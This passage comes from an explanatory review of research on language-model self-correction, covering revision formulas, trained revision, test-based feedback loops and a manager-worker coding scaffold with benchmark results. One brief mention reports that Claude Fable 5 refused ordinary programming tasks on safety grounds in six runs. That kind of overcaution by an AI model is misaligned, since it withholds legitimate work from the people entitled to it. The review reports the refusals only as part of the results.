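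| Task | Accuracy fell | No change | Accuracy rose | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 20 models | 0 | 8 | 60.9 points | 1.7 points |
| GSM8K | 10 models | 2 | 16 | 12.1 points | 25.5 points |
| Corr2Cause | 9 models | 3 | 14 | 41.2 points | 27.6 points |

The largest losses may partly reflect formatting, since an answer that the grading program could not read counted as wrong.

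Llama-3.1-8B made the 25.5-point gain on GSM8K, rising from 17.4% to 43.0%. It fixed 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers but made 44 of its 230 right answers (19.1%) wrong. The starting score is suspiciously low, and so are others in the study. Qwen2.5-72B began at 40.9% on GSM8K, while Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, measured 95.1% for the same model in a single call. A better first prompt might therefore have produced some of Llama's gain without any revision.

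The wording of the revision prompt also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell with all five, but it fell least with a neutral request to double-check. Prompts that pushed the models harder to change their answers led them to correct more wrong answers, but also to change even more right answers to wrong ones.

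### Recovery and harm

Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers on BoolQ, the same share as the smaller Llama on GSM8K, and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because those changes introduced 159 errors and corrected only 122. The model had started at 89.3% accuracy, so it had many more right answers than wrong ones.

Let *A* be the initial accuracy, *R* the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers that revision fixes) and *H* the harm rate (the share of right answers that it spoils). Out of *N* tasks, the model gets (1 − *A*)*N* wrong at first and revision fixes (1 − *A*)*RN* of them. It gets *AN* right and revision spoils *AHN* of those. Subtracting the losses from the gains and dividing by *N* gives the change in accuracy:

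$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH$$

Suppose revision corrects 35% of wrong answers (*R* = 0.35) and makes 10% of right ones wrong (*H* = 0.10). A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 0.5 × 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. A model that starts at 90% changes by 0.1 × 0.35 − 0.9 × 0.10 = −0.055, a loss of 5.5 points. The second model loses accuracy at the same rates because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose.

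*MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, shows the same pattern within one benchmark. When five models without built-in reasoning tried to correct their own answers, they improved 233 and worsened 342. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions but by only 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer correct answers to lose.

### Repeating the revision

If both rates stay constant, the same formula predicts what happens over many rounds. The accuracy after round *t* consists of the right answers that survive and the wrong ones that revision fixes:

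$$A_t = A_{t-1}(1-H) + (1-A_{t-1})R$$

Accuracy stops changing when gains and losses balance, which happens at

$$A^* = \frac{R}{R+H}$$

With the rates above, this is 0.35/0.45, or about 78%. Each round multiplies the distance from that value by 1 − *R* − *H*, here 0.55, so that

$$A_t = A^* + (1-R-H)^t (A_0 - A^*)$$

| Rounds of revision | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 84.5% |
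| 2 | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 79.8% |
| 5 | 76.4% | 78.4% |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in different notation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. Their "critique score" is *R*, and their "confidence level" is 1 − *H*. They measured both rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for a selection of mostly small models and eight datasets. They also gave Llama3-8B starting answers with accuracies from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy always ended up near the same value. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered that value below the model's initial accuracy on GSM8K, so every further round made the answers worse.

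With a perfect checker, the loop never revises a right answer, so *H* is zero and accuracy approaches 100% as long as *R* is above zero. This is why the loops that stopped at the correct answer looked so effective.

Constant rates are an approximation that fails most clearly when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose revision fixes 70% of the easier half of a model's mistakes and none of the harder half. The first round fixes 35 of 100 wrong answers. Only 15 of the remaining 65 are from the easier half, so the second round fixes 10 or 11, and the recovery rate drops from 35% to 16%. Accuracy therefore levels off sooner than the formula predicts.

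The prompt can also change between rounds. Yang and colleagues passed on only the latest answer, whereas Self-Refine keeps the full history. Earlier mistakes in the context can cause new ones. Some models stop revising. In Zhang's GSM8K test, Olmo-3-7B kept every readable answer, so its rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones were both zero, and its accuracy stayed at 40.4%.

The comparison between 50% and 90% assumes equal rates to isolate the effect of the starting score, but two models rarely have the same rates. A stronger model may also be better at leaving right answers alone. Both rates need to be measured for the particular model, task and prompt.

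### Tasks where checking is easy

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results with five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They chose tasks on which they expected a second look to be useful. When they pooled the models' results, revision helped on every benchmark.

The clearest gains came on SAT puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding the values can be hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula, which is already in the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. Haiku never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and no model did so on more than 2.1% of all the puzzles.

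The losses were much larger on tasks where answers are harder to check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of all questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3%. Only 34.2% of its first answers were right, so it lost 27% of them. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues compared revision with a single answer, so their results do not show whether voting among separate attempts would have done better with the same number of calls.

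### Correction within one response

A model can also correct itself before it finishes its response. To test this, Silver and colleagues had each model write the first 100 tokens of a maths solution, had another model insert a mistake, and then let the original model continue. In one case, the problem set overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote that the rate in the problem was 1.2 and redid the calculation.

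Such recoveries were common only in the stronger models. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved 96.4% of problems normally and 89.3% after the inserted mistake. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B from 88.0% to 10.8%.

A model can fail to correct a mistake that it is able to recognise. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in accuracy from the first case to the second, so a model that fell from 80% to 28% would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

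Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". The typical example contains 30 such words in one large dataset written by reasoning models and 170 in another. Training one model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced its blind spot by 76%.

Inserted errors are probably easier to notice than natural ones, because they often contradict something in the prompt. When Tsui showed models their own mistakes as if they came from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A prompt can help a model spot errors only if the model already has the ability to do so.

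Reasoning models correct themselves unprompted much more often than similar models without reasoning training. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) found self-correction in 21% to 55% of responses from reasoning models and 3% to 15% of responses from the others. They also sampled eight responses per maths problem from a reasoning version and an ordinary version of Qwen3-4B. Among responses to the same problem, those with a self-correction were right more often than those without, by 27 percentage points for the reasoning version and 8 for the ordinary one. This correlation doesn't show that self-correction caused the higher accuracy, and the model that labelled the responses had access to the correct answers, which may have influenced its labels.

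Much of the checking that reasoning models write out achieves little. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. More than 90% of these further passes left the answer unchanged. Together, the passes took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The study does not count corrections made before the first complete answer, which may provide much of the benefit of checking. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that R1's checks after an answer fixed only five failed answers, all by changing their format.

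### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach revision directly. They first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections, but it improved little. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, and the trained model made different ones. Training also tended to produce a model that gave its best answer first and then did not change it. In one version, revision corrected no wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong.

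The SCoRe method trains a model on its own mistakes in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model, so that the model cannot succeed just by improving its first answer. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. A program checks the answers during training, but the finished model revises without those checks.

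| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH | First attempt | After revision | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

The model became somewhat better at fixing mistakes, but most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. If the harm rate had stayed at 30%, revision would still have lowered accuracy.

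SCoRe also beat repeated sampling with the same number of responses. With 32 responses per problem, majority voting alone added 7.4 points, while drawing 16 responses, revising each once and then voting added 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, so later rounds may work less well.

A strong reasoning model may gain little from a separate revision. On open-ended problems from the reasoning benchmark BBEH, Stav and colleagues found that revision raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 35.3% to 47.0%, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview's only from 80.9% to 82.3%. Gemini had fewer mistakes to fix, and it also fixed a smaller share of them, 9% compared with 22%. Revision also did Gemini little harm, turning only 0.5% of its right answers into wrong ones.

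## What outside feedback adds

Outside feedback is information that the model did not generate itself, such as a test result or a person's comment. It helps a loop in two ways. First, a reliable test stops the loop at the first right answer, so revision can't spoil it. In the previous section's example, revising every answer lowered a model's 90% accuracy by 5.5 points. If a test limits revision to the wrong answers, accuracy rises by 3.5 points instead, even though the model is no better at revising.

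Detailed outside feedback can also show the model what to change. A test alone lets independent attempts stop at the first success, so the detail helps only if it improves on those extra attempts.

### Kinds of feedback

Some feedback leaves the model much more to work out than other feedback. The leap-year program from the first section returned 29 days for February 1900, and the loop could respond in several ways:

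| Feedback | Example | What the model still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "The program failed." | The mistake and the repair |
| Error trace | The line and type of error, if the program had crashed | The cause and the repair |
| Failed test case | "1900 returned 29, expected 28." | The rule that the program breaks |
| Criticism informed by the grading criteria | "Check how you treat century years." | The exact rule |
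| Human comment | "Century years need to be divisible by 400." | The edit |

This ranking is rough. A person may write a full correction or just "that's wrong", and a crash often points to the faulty line, while a failed test shows only a symptom. Feedback can also be mistaken, or contain text meant to mislead the model.

Models fix some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models up to ten attempts at 32 difficult LeetCode problems. They counted an error as fixed if the next program passed more tests. The models fixed 15 of 17 compile errors, about a third of wrong outputs and about a fifth of programs that ran too slowly. The feedback may partly explain the low rate for slow programs, since it was only a request for a faster algorithm, with no specific line or input. But some mistakes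 are also harder to fix than others, and a program that does not compile passes no tests, so almost any working program counts as an improvement.

### Self-Debugging

An early loop of this kind comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*. It needs no training, only a prompt with worked examples. A full round has three steps:

1. The model writes a program.
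2. It explains the program in words, as programmers sometimes explain their code to a rubber duck to find a bug.
3. A feedback message states whether the program is right. The verdict comes from tests if there are any, and otherwise from the model.

The loop repeats until the verdict is positive or the rounds run out.

In one example, the model has to write a database query for customers who have both an order marked "On Road" and one marked "Shipped". Its first query joins the two conditions with OR, which also returns customers with only one of them. The model explains the query, compares the explanation with the question and rejects the query. The second query uses AND, but no single order has two statuses, so the scaffold runs it and shows the model an empty table. The third query finds the two groups of customers separately and returns those in both.

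On Spider, a set of database questions without tests, explanation raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points overall and by 9 points on the hardest questions. On tasks with tests, the gains reached 12 points. For one of these tasks, translating C++ functions into Python, the prompt contained all ten tests used to grade each function. The comparison was stricter on a set of short Python problems, where the prompt contained one test and the two used for grading were hidden.

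### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a written lesson between attempts. A model called the actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt, often just as a success or a failure. After a failure, another model call takes the attempt and the score and produces a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently. The scaffold stores the note, resets the task and starts again with the latest notes, usually no more than three, in the prompt.

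One test used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. The evaluator was a simple rule that triggered a restart if the model kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The model often acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. With notes on such mistakes, GPT-3 completed 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 trials. A baseline that restarted without notes stopped improving after six or seven trials.

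On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each response with the correct answer, which is the kind of help Huang and colleagues objected to. The baselines had the same help, but their retries solved none of the questions they had initially failed. When the prompt included the relevant articles, Reflexion raised accuracy by 14 points. Having the model write notes raised accuracy by 8 points more than only including its last attempt in the prompt.

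Reflexion also scored 91% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 80% for GPT-4 on its own. The model wrote its own tests. Running them showed how the program actually behaved, but the expected results came from the model and could be wrong.

### Seq@K

To measure what feedback adds, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, compared it with the same number of independent attempts. Pass@k uses the same prompt *s* every time. Seq@K adds every earlier attempt *y* and the feedback *f* on it, so that attempt *t* comes from

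$$P(y_t \mid s, y_1, f_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, f_{t-1})$$

instead of $P(y_t \mid s)$. Both scores count a task as solved if any of the attempts passes. A Seq@K score therefore depends on the kind of feedback, and it means little unless the researchers report which kind they used.

The study covers 16 models and seven benchmarks. On one of them, CLBench DKR, the model has to apply specialist instructions, and a response must meet every item on a list of requirements. Yen and colleagues took the requirements that the first attempt failed and checked how many of them the best later attempt met. The results pool five models with 30 tasks each:

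| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a verdict that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Criticism from a model without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Criticism from a model with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Feedback that gave only a verdict, or came from a critic without the criteria, worked no better than fresh attempts. A critic with the criteria doubled the repair rate, and this critic did not have to be a stronger model. When Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 criticised their own answers using the criteria, they repaired 77% and 76% of the failed requirements, respectively. With five attempts per task, Opus 4.7 solved half of the tasks with this feedback and 7% without it.

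A critic that has seen the grading criteria reveals some of what the grader will look for, even if it only asks questions. The 73.8% figure is therefore a fair guide to working with a user who knows what a good answer must contain, but a poor one for tasks where nobody knows that yet.

On programming tasks, a bare verdict helped some models. HumanEval Pro asks for a solution to a simple problem and then for a harder function that builds on it. The scores below are averages over three runs on 40 tasks, with five attempts per task:

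| Model | Independent attempts | Bare verdict | Details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

When told that a program had failed, Sonnet could often work out why on its own. Qwen3 Coder Flash could not, but with test details it scored higher than Sonnet did with five independent attempts. Sonnet regained a large lead when given the same details.

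These gains also partly reflect what the feedback revealed about the grading tests. Each message showed up to two failed tests with their expected outputs, and the same tests determined the grade. In 15 of the original 100 programming tasks, the tests called a function that the prompt never named, so the model had to guess the name or learn it from the feedback. Yen and colleagues removed those tasks from the comparison but note that other defects may remain. When a task leaves out a requirement and the feedback supplies it, the gain is little evidence of debugging ability.

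### Gains from retries and gains from feedback

A model that benefits from more independent attempts does not necessarily benefit from feedback. Yen and colleagues compared the two methods across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, none of them in programming. Final scores under the two methods had a correlation of +0.68, largely because both scores include the first attempt. When they counted only the gains from attempts two to five, the correlation was −0.08.

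The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to +0.31, so the relationship could be moderate in either direction. There was also little variation to compare, because independent attempts added nothing in 11 of the 26 combinations.

The score used to choose a model can still matter a great deal. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who tries four models on ten HumanEval Pro tasks and then uses the best one in a feedback loop. Choosing by pass@5 led to an average score of 70.8% on new tasks, while choosing by success within three attempts with feedback led to 96.8%, and the trial cost less.

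### Ignored feedback and broken requirements

Clear feedback often fails to produce the right change. In the programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the failed program, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never submitted a copy. On one of the defective tasks, the feedback showed that the tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`, but Qwen had given its function a different name. Qwen commented on the mismatch in its fourth attempt without renaming the function, and its fifth attempt was identical to its first. Sonnet changed the name and passed on its second attempt.

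Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions from four benchmarks by how much of the feedback they addressed. It judged that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. Many revisions that addressed all of the feedback still failed because they broke something that had worked. For example, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast while meeting 18 requirements. Its first attempt failed four requirements and its fourth failed only one. The fifth met that requirement but failed another that the fourth had met.

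Even if the loop stops at the first fully correct answer, a wrong answer with 17 correct parts still goes back for revision, and the model can spoil any of those parts. The scaffold can also remove useful information between rounds. Replacing earlier attempts with a summary lowered success by 14.4 points on the medical benchmark HealthBench, though it made little difference in programming.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much very good feedback can improve a model's answers. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, had up to ten rounds to correct their answers. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback with access to the correct answer and, where available, the full solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback.

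The detailed messages helped. On AIME maths problems, Maverick reached 73.3% with them, 26.7 points more than with a bare verdict. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by acting on all the sound feedback. The best models were still 15% to 25% below that level on AIME. Two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved some of the questions, and the researchers attributed 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the version and the benchmark, to the model not using clear and accurate feedback.

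On the multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two options, even though ten rounds were enough to try them all. A model that never repeated a rejected answer would eventually get everything right. Forcing the models to avoid earlier answers raised scores but did not close the gap.

Jiang and colleagues found no sign that high confidence, familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps caused models to leave corrections unused. Different models also got stuck on different questions. They call the problem resistance, but a model may either fail to take a correction into account or be unable to carry out the step it requires. The second explanation seems likely in one of their tests, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 16, where no model scored above 20%.

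### When smaller models gain more

Smaller models make more mistakes, so feedback has more to correct. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, inserted errors into good responses to difficult questions, for instance by reversing a condition in a program. Two models then tried to improve the responses, with and without simulated comments from a user:

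| Errors fixed | No comment | "There is a mistake" | What is wrong | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

With the most detailed comment, the small model, Qwen, gained 31.6 points and the large one, Gemini, gained 9.3. Much of this difference is because Qwen had more errors left to fix. Without help, it left 50.8% of the errors in place, while Gemini left 13.7%. With the comment, the models fixed similar shares of those errors, a little over 60% for Qwen and about two thirds for Gemini.

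When the researchers used real comments from recorded conversations, Gemini's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. Qwen again gained more points, but the comments removed only about a third of its remaining failures, compared with nearly two thirds of Gemini's. These figures are less certain because the grading model's judgments agreed only weakly with those of human graders on real conversations.

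The comments also contained information that a model judge could not easily replace. In some of the real conversations, Gemini fixed the problem when it revised with the user's comment but not when it revised without it. When a stronger Gemini model compared the two revisions in these cases without seeing the comment, it preferred the corrected one only 34% of the time. A loop that used this judge to choose between them would often have discarded the correction.

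### When the smallest models gain nothing

Other tasks show the opposite pattern. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The models had to write out a full list of moves without running any code. After a failure, they had up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position.

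Llama 3.1 8B solved none of the 50 puzzles, whatever kind of feedback it got. GPT-5-Thinking rose from 30% to 68% when the prompt demonstrated a search method and the feedback named the error and gave the length of the shortest solution. But with a different prompt, it did worse as the feedback became more detailed. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached their best score, 18%, by continuing from the saved position without feedback.

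Repairing real software gave a similar result. In *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 268 software packages that worked on one type of processor but failed to build on another. After each failed repair, the model received the new build log and a record of its earlier changes. On the 163 packages moving to ARM processors, GPT-5 had repaired 36.8% after one round and 63.2% after three. Qwen2.5-3B, a model small enough to run locally, repaired only 4.9% in total.

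Size is only part of the explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 9.8% through all three rounds because it usually edited files only in the first round and then resubmitted the package unchanged. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same round-by-round results and notes that all of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. This may have affected the results, because in Zhang and Kothari's programming study DeepSeek-R1 kept improving over many rounds, while DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training, levelled off after one or two. Neither the build study nor the programming study included independent attempts for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from having more tries.

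The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that some feedback leaves the model much more work than other feedback. A small model has plenty of wrong answers to correct, but feedback doesn't help if the model can't fix any of them. After a comment that a condition is reversed, the model has only one edit to make. After a message that a puzzle move was illegal, it still has to work out the whole plan. After a build log, it has to find the right files, change them, repackage them and upload the result.

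When user comments explained how to fix an error instead of only what was wrong, Qwen3-8B gained 15 more points, but Gemini 3 Flash gained only 3 more. The larger model could usually work out the repair once it knew the problem. This evidence is limited because the experiment compared only two models and used planted errors, which are often easier to repair than natural ones.

Accurate feedback can still leave out information the model needs. In a last experiment, Schepanowski and Ling had the models choose one puzzle move at a time from a list of legal moves. None of the models, including GPT-5-Thinking, solved any puzzles. Each prompt gave the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, but no list of earlier positions. All of GPT-5-Thinking's runs ended when it returned to a position it had already visited.

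## Carrying plans and work across calls

To build on earlier work, a loop has to put that work into the next prompt or store it where the model can look it up. The puzzle prompts carried over only the previous move.

The simplest form of memory is the full transcript, but it grows with every round. If each round adds 5,000 tokens, the fortieth prompt is 200,000 tokens long and the forty prompts total 4.1 million. Notes limited to 10,000 tokens per prompt would total at most 400,000. A long transcript can also make the model less accurate, a problem called context rot, and old mistakes in it can lead to new ones.

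### Transcripts, summaries and files

Any memory scheme is a rule for choosing what the model reads next. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) writes this rule as a function Π that takes everything produced so far, *x*, and returns the part that goes into the next prompt, Π(*x*). Applying the rule a second time changes nothing, so Π(Π(*x*)) = Π(*x*). With a full transcript, Π(*x*) = *x*. A sliding window keeps only the most recent text.

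Many coding products use compaction, in which the model summarizes the older part of the conversation when the context window is nearly full and continues from the summary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that it is hard to predict which details later turns will need, and a detail missing from the summary is lost unless the scaffold has stored the original. Anthropic's hosted agents therefore keep a complete log outside the context window, and the scaffold can fetch any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. How much the lost detail matters depends on the task. In the Seq@K experiments, summaries hurt performance on a medical benchmark but hardly affected it in programming.

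A scaffold can also drop the conversation altogether and start a fresh call that reads the plan, the notes and the unfinished work from files. Anything not saved in those files is lost, which clears away old mistakes and dead ends but can also discard useful information.

### A manager, workers and a shared folder

Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, tested a loop of this kind on programming problems. The name stands for "Gorilla vs. 5 Humans". One model plays every role, each time in a new call with a short, generic prompt. The calls communicate only through a folder that holds the problem, a plan, a file of notes and the current program. The loop runs as follows:

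1. The manager reads the problem and writes a strategy of three to six sentences and a list of three to six tasks.
2. A worker brainstorms without writing a program. It adds the main difficulty, possible approaches and likely pitfalls to the notes.
3. The manager merges the plan and the brainstorm into one task list. It then either declares the problem solved or names the next task.
4. A new worker carries out that task. It reads the plan, the notes and the current program, rewrites the program and the notes, and suggests what to do next.
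5. The scaffold runs the new program on the problem's public tests, if it has any that the scaffold can run. The manager gets the verdict and the first failed case, and the loop returns to step 3. A failed test overrules a manager that has declared the problem solved.
6. If the loop ends without the manager's approval, a last worker writes the final program.

The loop runs for at most ten rounds of manager and worker, and it stops early if the manager assigns exactly the same task twice in a row. If a worker reaches the output limit, a short extra call summarises its unfinished reasoning so the manager can still use it. The plan can't exceed 4,000 characters or the notes 8,000, so the prompts stay short however long the loop runs.

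Only step 5 brings in outside feedback. Everything else in the folder comes from the problem statement or from the model.

### Cheap models level with Claude Fable 5

The test set was the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench. Gao and colleagues ran five models through it five times with the loop and five times with a single call per problem. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model, ran only with single calls. All the models could reason before answering, and each call could produce up to 128,000 tokens. A "pass" in the table is one run through all 100 problems:

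| Model | One call | In the loop | Cost per pass, one call | Cost per pass, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | not run | $61.11 | not run |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | $2.73 | $5.76 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | $18.95 | $47.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | $3.46 | $15.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | $3.41 | $11.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | $0.41 | $1.50 |

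Every model did better in the loop than when called once, and chance is unlikely to explain any of these gains. Across 500 pairs of runs, Flash-Next solved 49 problems in the loop that it had missed with a single call, and missed 5 that it had solved with a single call.

The lead over Fable 5 is much less certain. Flash-Next scored 2.6 points higher, but the p-value is 0.56 after correcting for tests of five models, so the difference could easily be chance. The one-sided 95% lower bound is a deficit of 0.1 points. This is good evidence that Flash-Next in the loop roughly matched a single call to Fable 5, but only weak evidence that it was better. Qwen3.8-27B led by 2.0 points, with a lower bound of a 0.8-point deficit.

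Fable 5 also lost points for reasons unrelated to programming skill. It returned no program in nine of its 500 runs, including six in which it refused the task on safety grounds. Among the runs that produced a program, it scored 92.1%, which narrows the gap to 0.9 points.

The cost advantage is clearer for Flash-Next, which cost about 9% as much as Fable 5. It generated almost ten times as many tokens, but at less than a hundredth of the price per token. For Qwen3.8-27B, the saving would disappear if its price rose by 28%, which is within the range that hosting companies charge. Luna in the loop scored 81.2%, about the same as the 80.8% from a single call to Terra, a larger model in the same family, at less than half the cost.

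### The grader corrections

These scores depend on two repairs to the benchmark's grader. Before the repairs, Flash-Next in the loop and Fable 5 called once both scored 87.4%, and Qwen3.8-27B in the loop scored 3 points lower.

One fault in the grader affected programs that read their input with the Python command `sys.stdin.buffer.readline()`. The grader gave them the first line every time, so correct programs failed. It had marked 86% of the 371 programs that used the command wrong, compared with 18% of the others. Fable 5 never used the command, while Terra's score in the loop rose by 12.6 points after the repair. The loop's own test run handled the command properly, so it could pass a program that the grader then rejected.

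The other fault was in the answer keys. Four of the 100 problems have more than one valid answer, but the grader accepted only the stored one. Gao and colleagues judged the answers to these four by the rules of the original contests, which raised the scores of both Fable 5 and Flash-Next in the loop by 3.0 points.

Both repairs look justified, and the researchers applied them to every model. They regraded only programs that had failed, so scores could only rise. But the choice of grader changed the scores by more than the gap between the two leading models.

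### What produced the gains

Part of the gain came from avoiding the output limit. Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit in 150 of its 500 single calls, and 35 calls produced no program. The loop solved 28 of those 35 cases, which accounts for 5.6 points of the model's 25.6-point gain. The limit may have lowered the single-call score by more than that, because the grader's software graded some of the other cut-off calls on drafts it found in the unfinished reasoning.

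Raising the limit to 250,000 tokens per call increased the model's score only to 70.0%, and the model got stuck in some calls. On one problem it repeated the same sentence about letter substitutions 7,743 times. The loop helps this model by cutting such reasoning short and starting again from a written plan. But this can't explain the gains of 7.2 points for Terra and 10.8 for Luna, since neither model reached the limit.

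The public tests are another possible cause. They told the manager when a program was wrong, and a single call has no way to run anything. Only 73 of the problems had tests in a format the scaffold could run. An earlier version of the loop did not run tests at all, and some models still gained from it:

| Model in the earlier version | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 88% → 95% | not run |
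| Kimi-K3 | 86% → 86% | 33% → 76% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62% → 69% | 26% → 40% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 26% → 44% | 35% → 27% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | unusable | 18% → 21% |

Tests are therefore not essential, but the table can't show how much they added to the newer version. No model ran in both versions, and the earlier one also allowed only four rounds, had no summaries of cut-off reasoning and did not limit the length of the notes. The figures are also rough, because each comes from one pass and the models ran through a gateway that sometimes dropped or shortened responses.

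Kimi-K3's results suggest that planning matters. Without reasoning, the model starts coding immediately in a single call, and the loop more than doubled its score by making it plan first. With reasoning, the model could plan within the call, and the loop did not improve its score.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to splitting up problems and saving work, based on transcripts of problems that only the loop solved. In one, Qwen3.8-27B found the key idea in its single call but used all 250,000 tokens rechecking details. In the loop, it wrote the same idea into the plan, and a worker turned it into a program. In another, Luna's single call tracked a complicated set of unfinished paths through a tree and never got it right. In the loop, the brainstorm established that at most two such paths could meet at any point, and the resulting program was half as long. These mechanisms are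 plausible, but the researchers picked cases in which the loop had succeeded, so the transcripts do not show how often each mechanism contributed.

### Losses and missing comparisons

Written plans can also do harm. Qwen3.6-35B without reasoning fell from 35% to 27% in the table above, though five further passes with a limit of 16,000 tokens showed no clear change (28.2% to 27.4%). On one problem, the efficient method that the single call had used came up in the brainstorm but was rejected as too error-prone. The plan used a slower method, and the worker also introduced a bug. Every later worker reads the same plan and notes, so a bad early decision persists. Gao and colleagues suggest giving some workers only the original problem, so that the manager has an independent attempt.

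The study also lacks a comparison at equal token use. The loop generated two to four times as many tokens as single calls to the same model. For Flash-Next, the ratio was about two, so a natural comparison would be two independent calls, with the public tests used to choose between their answers. This would need no manager, plan or notes, and it is unknown how much of the 8.8-point gain it would achieve.

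Fable 5 didn't get a loop either, because of the expense. Opus 5's rise from 88% to 95% suggests that strong models can benefit too. The results support using a cheap model with a scaffold over calling an expensive model once, but they don't show that the cheap model would match the expensive one if both had the scaffold.

The models may also have trained on many of these problems, which makes the comparison with Fable 5 less reliable than the gains within each model.

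### Recursive Language Models

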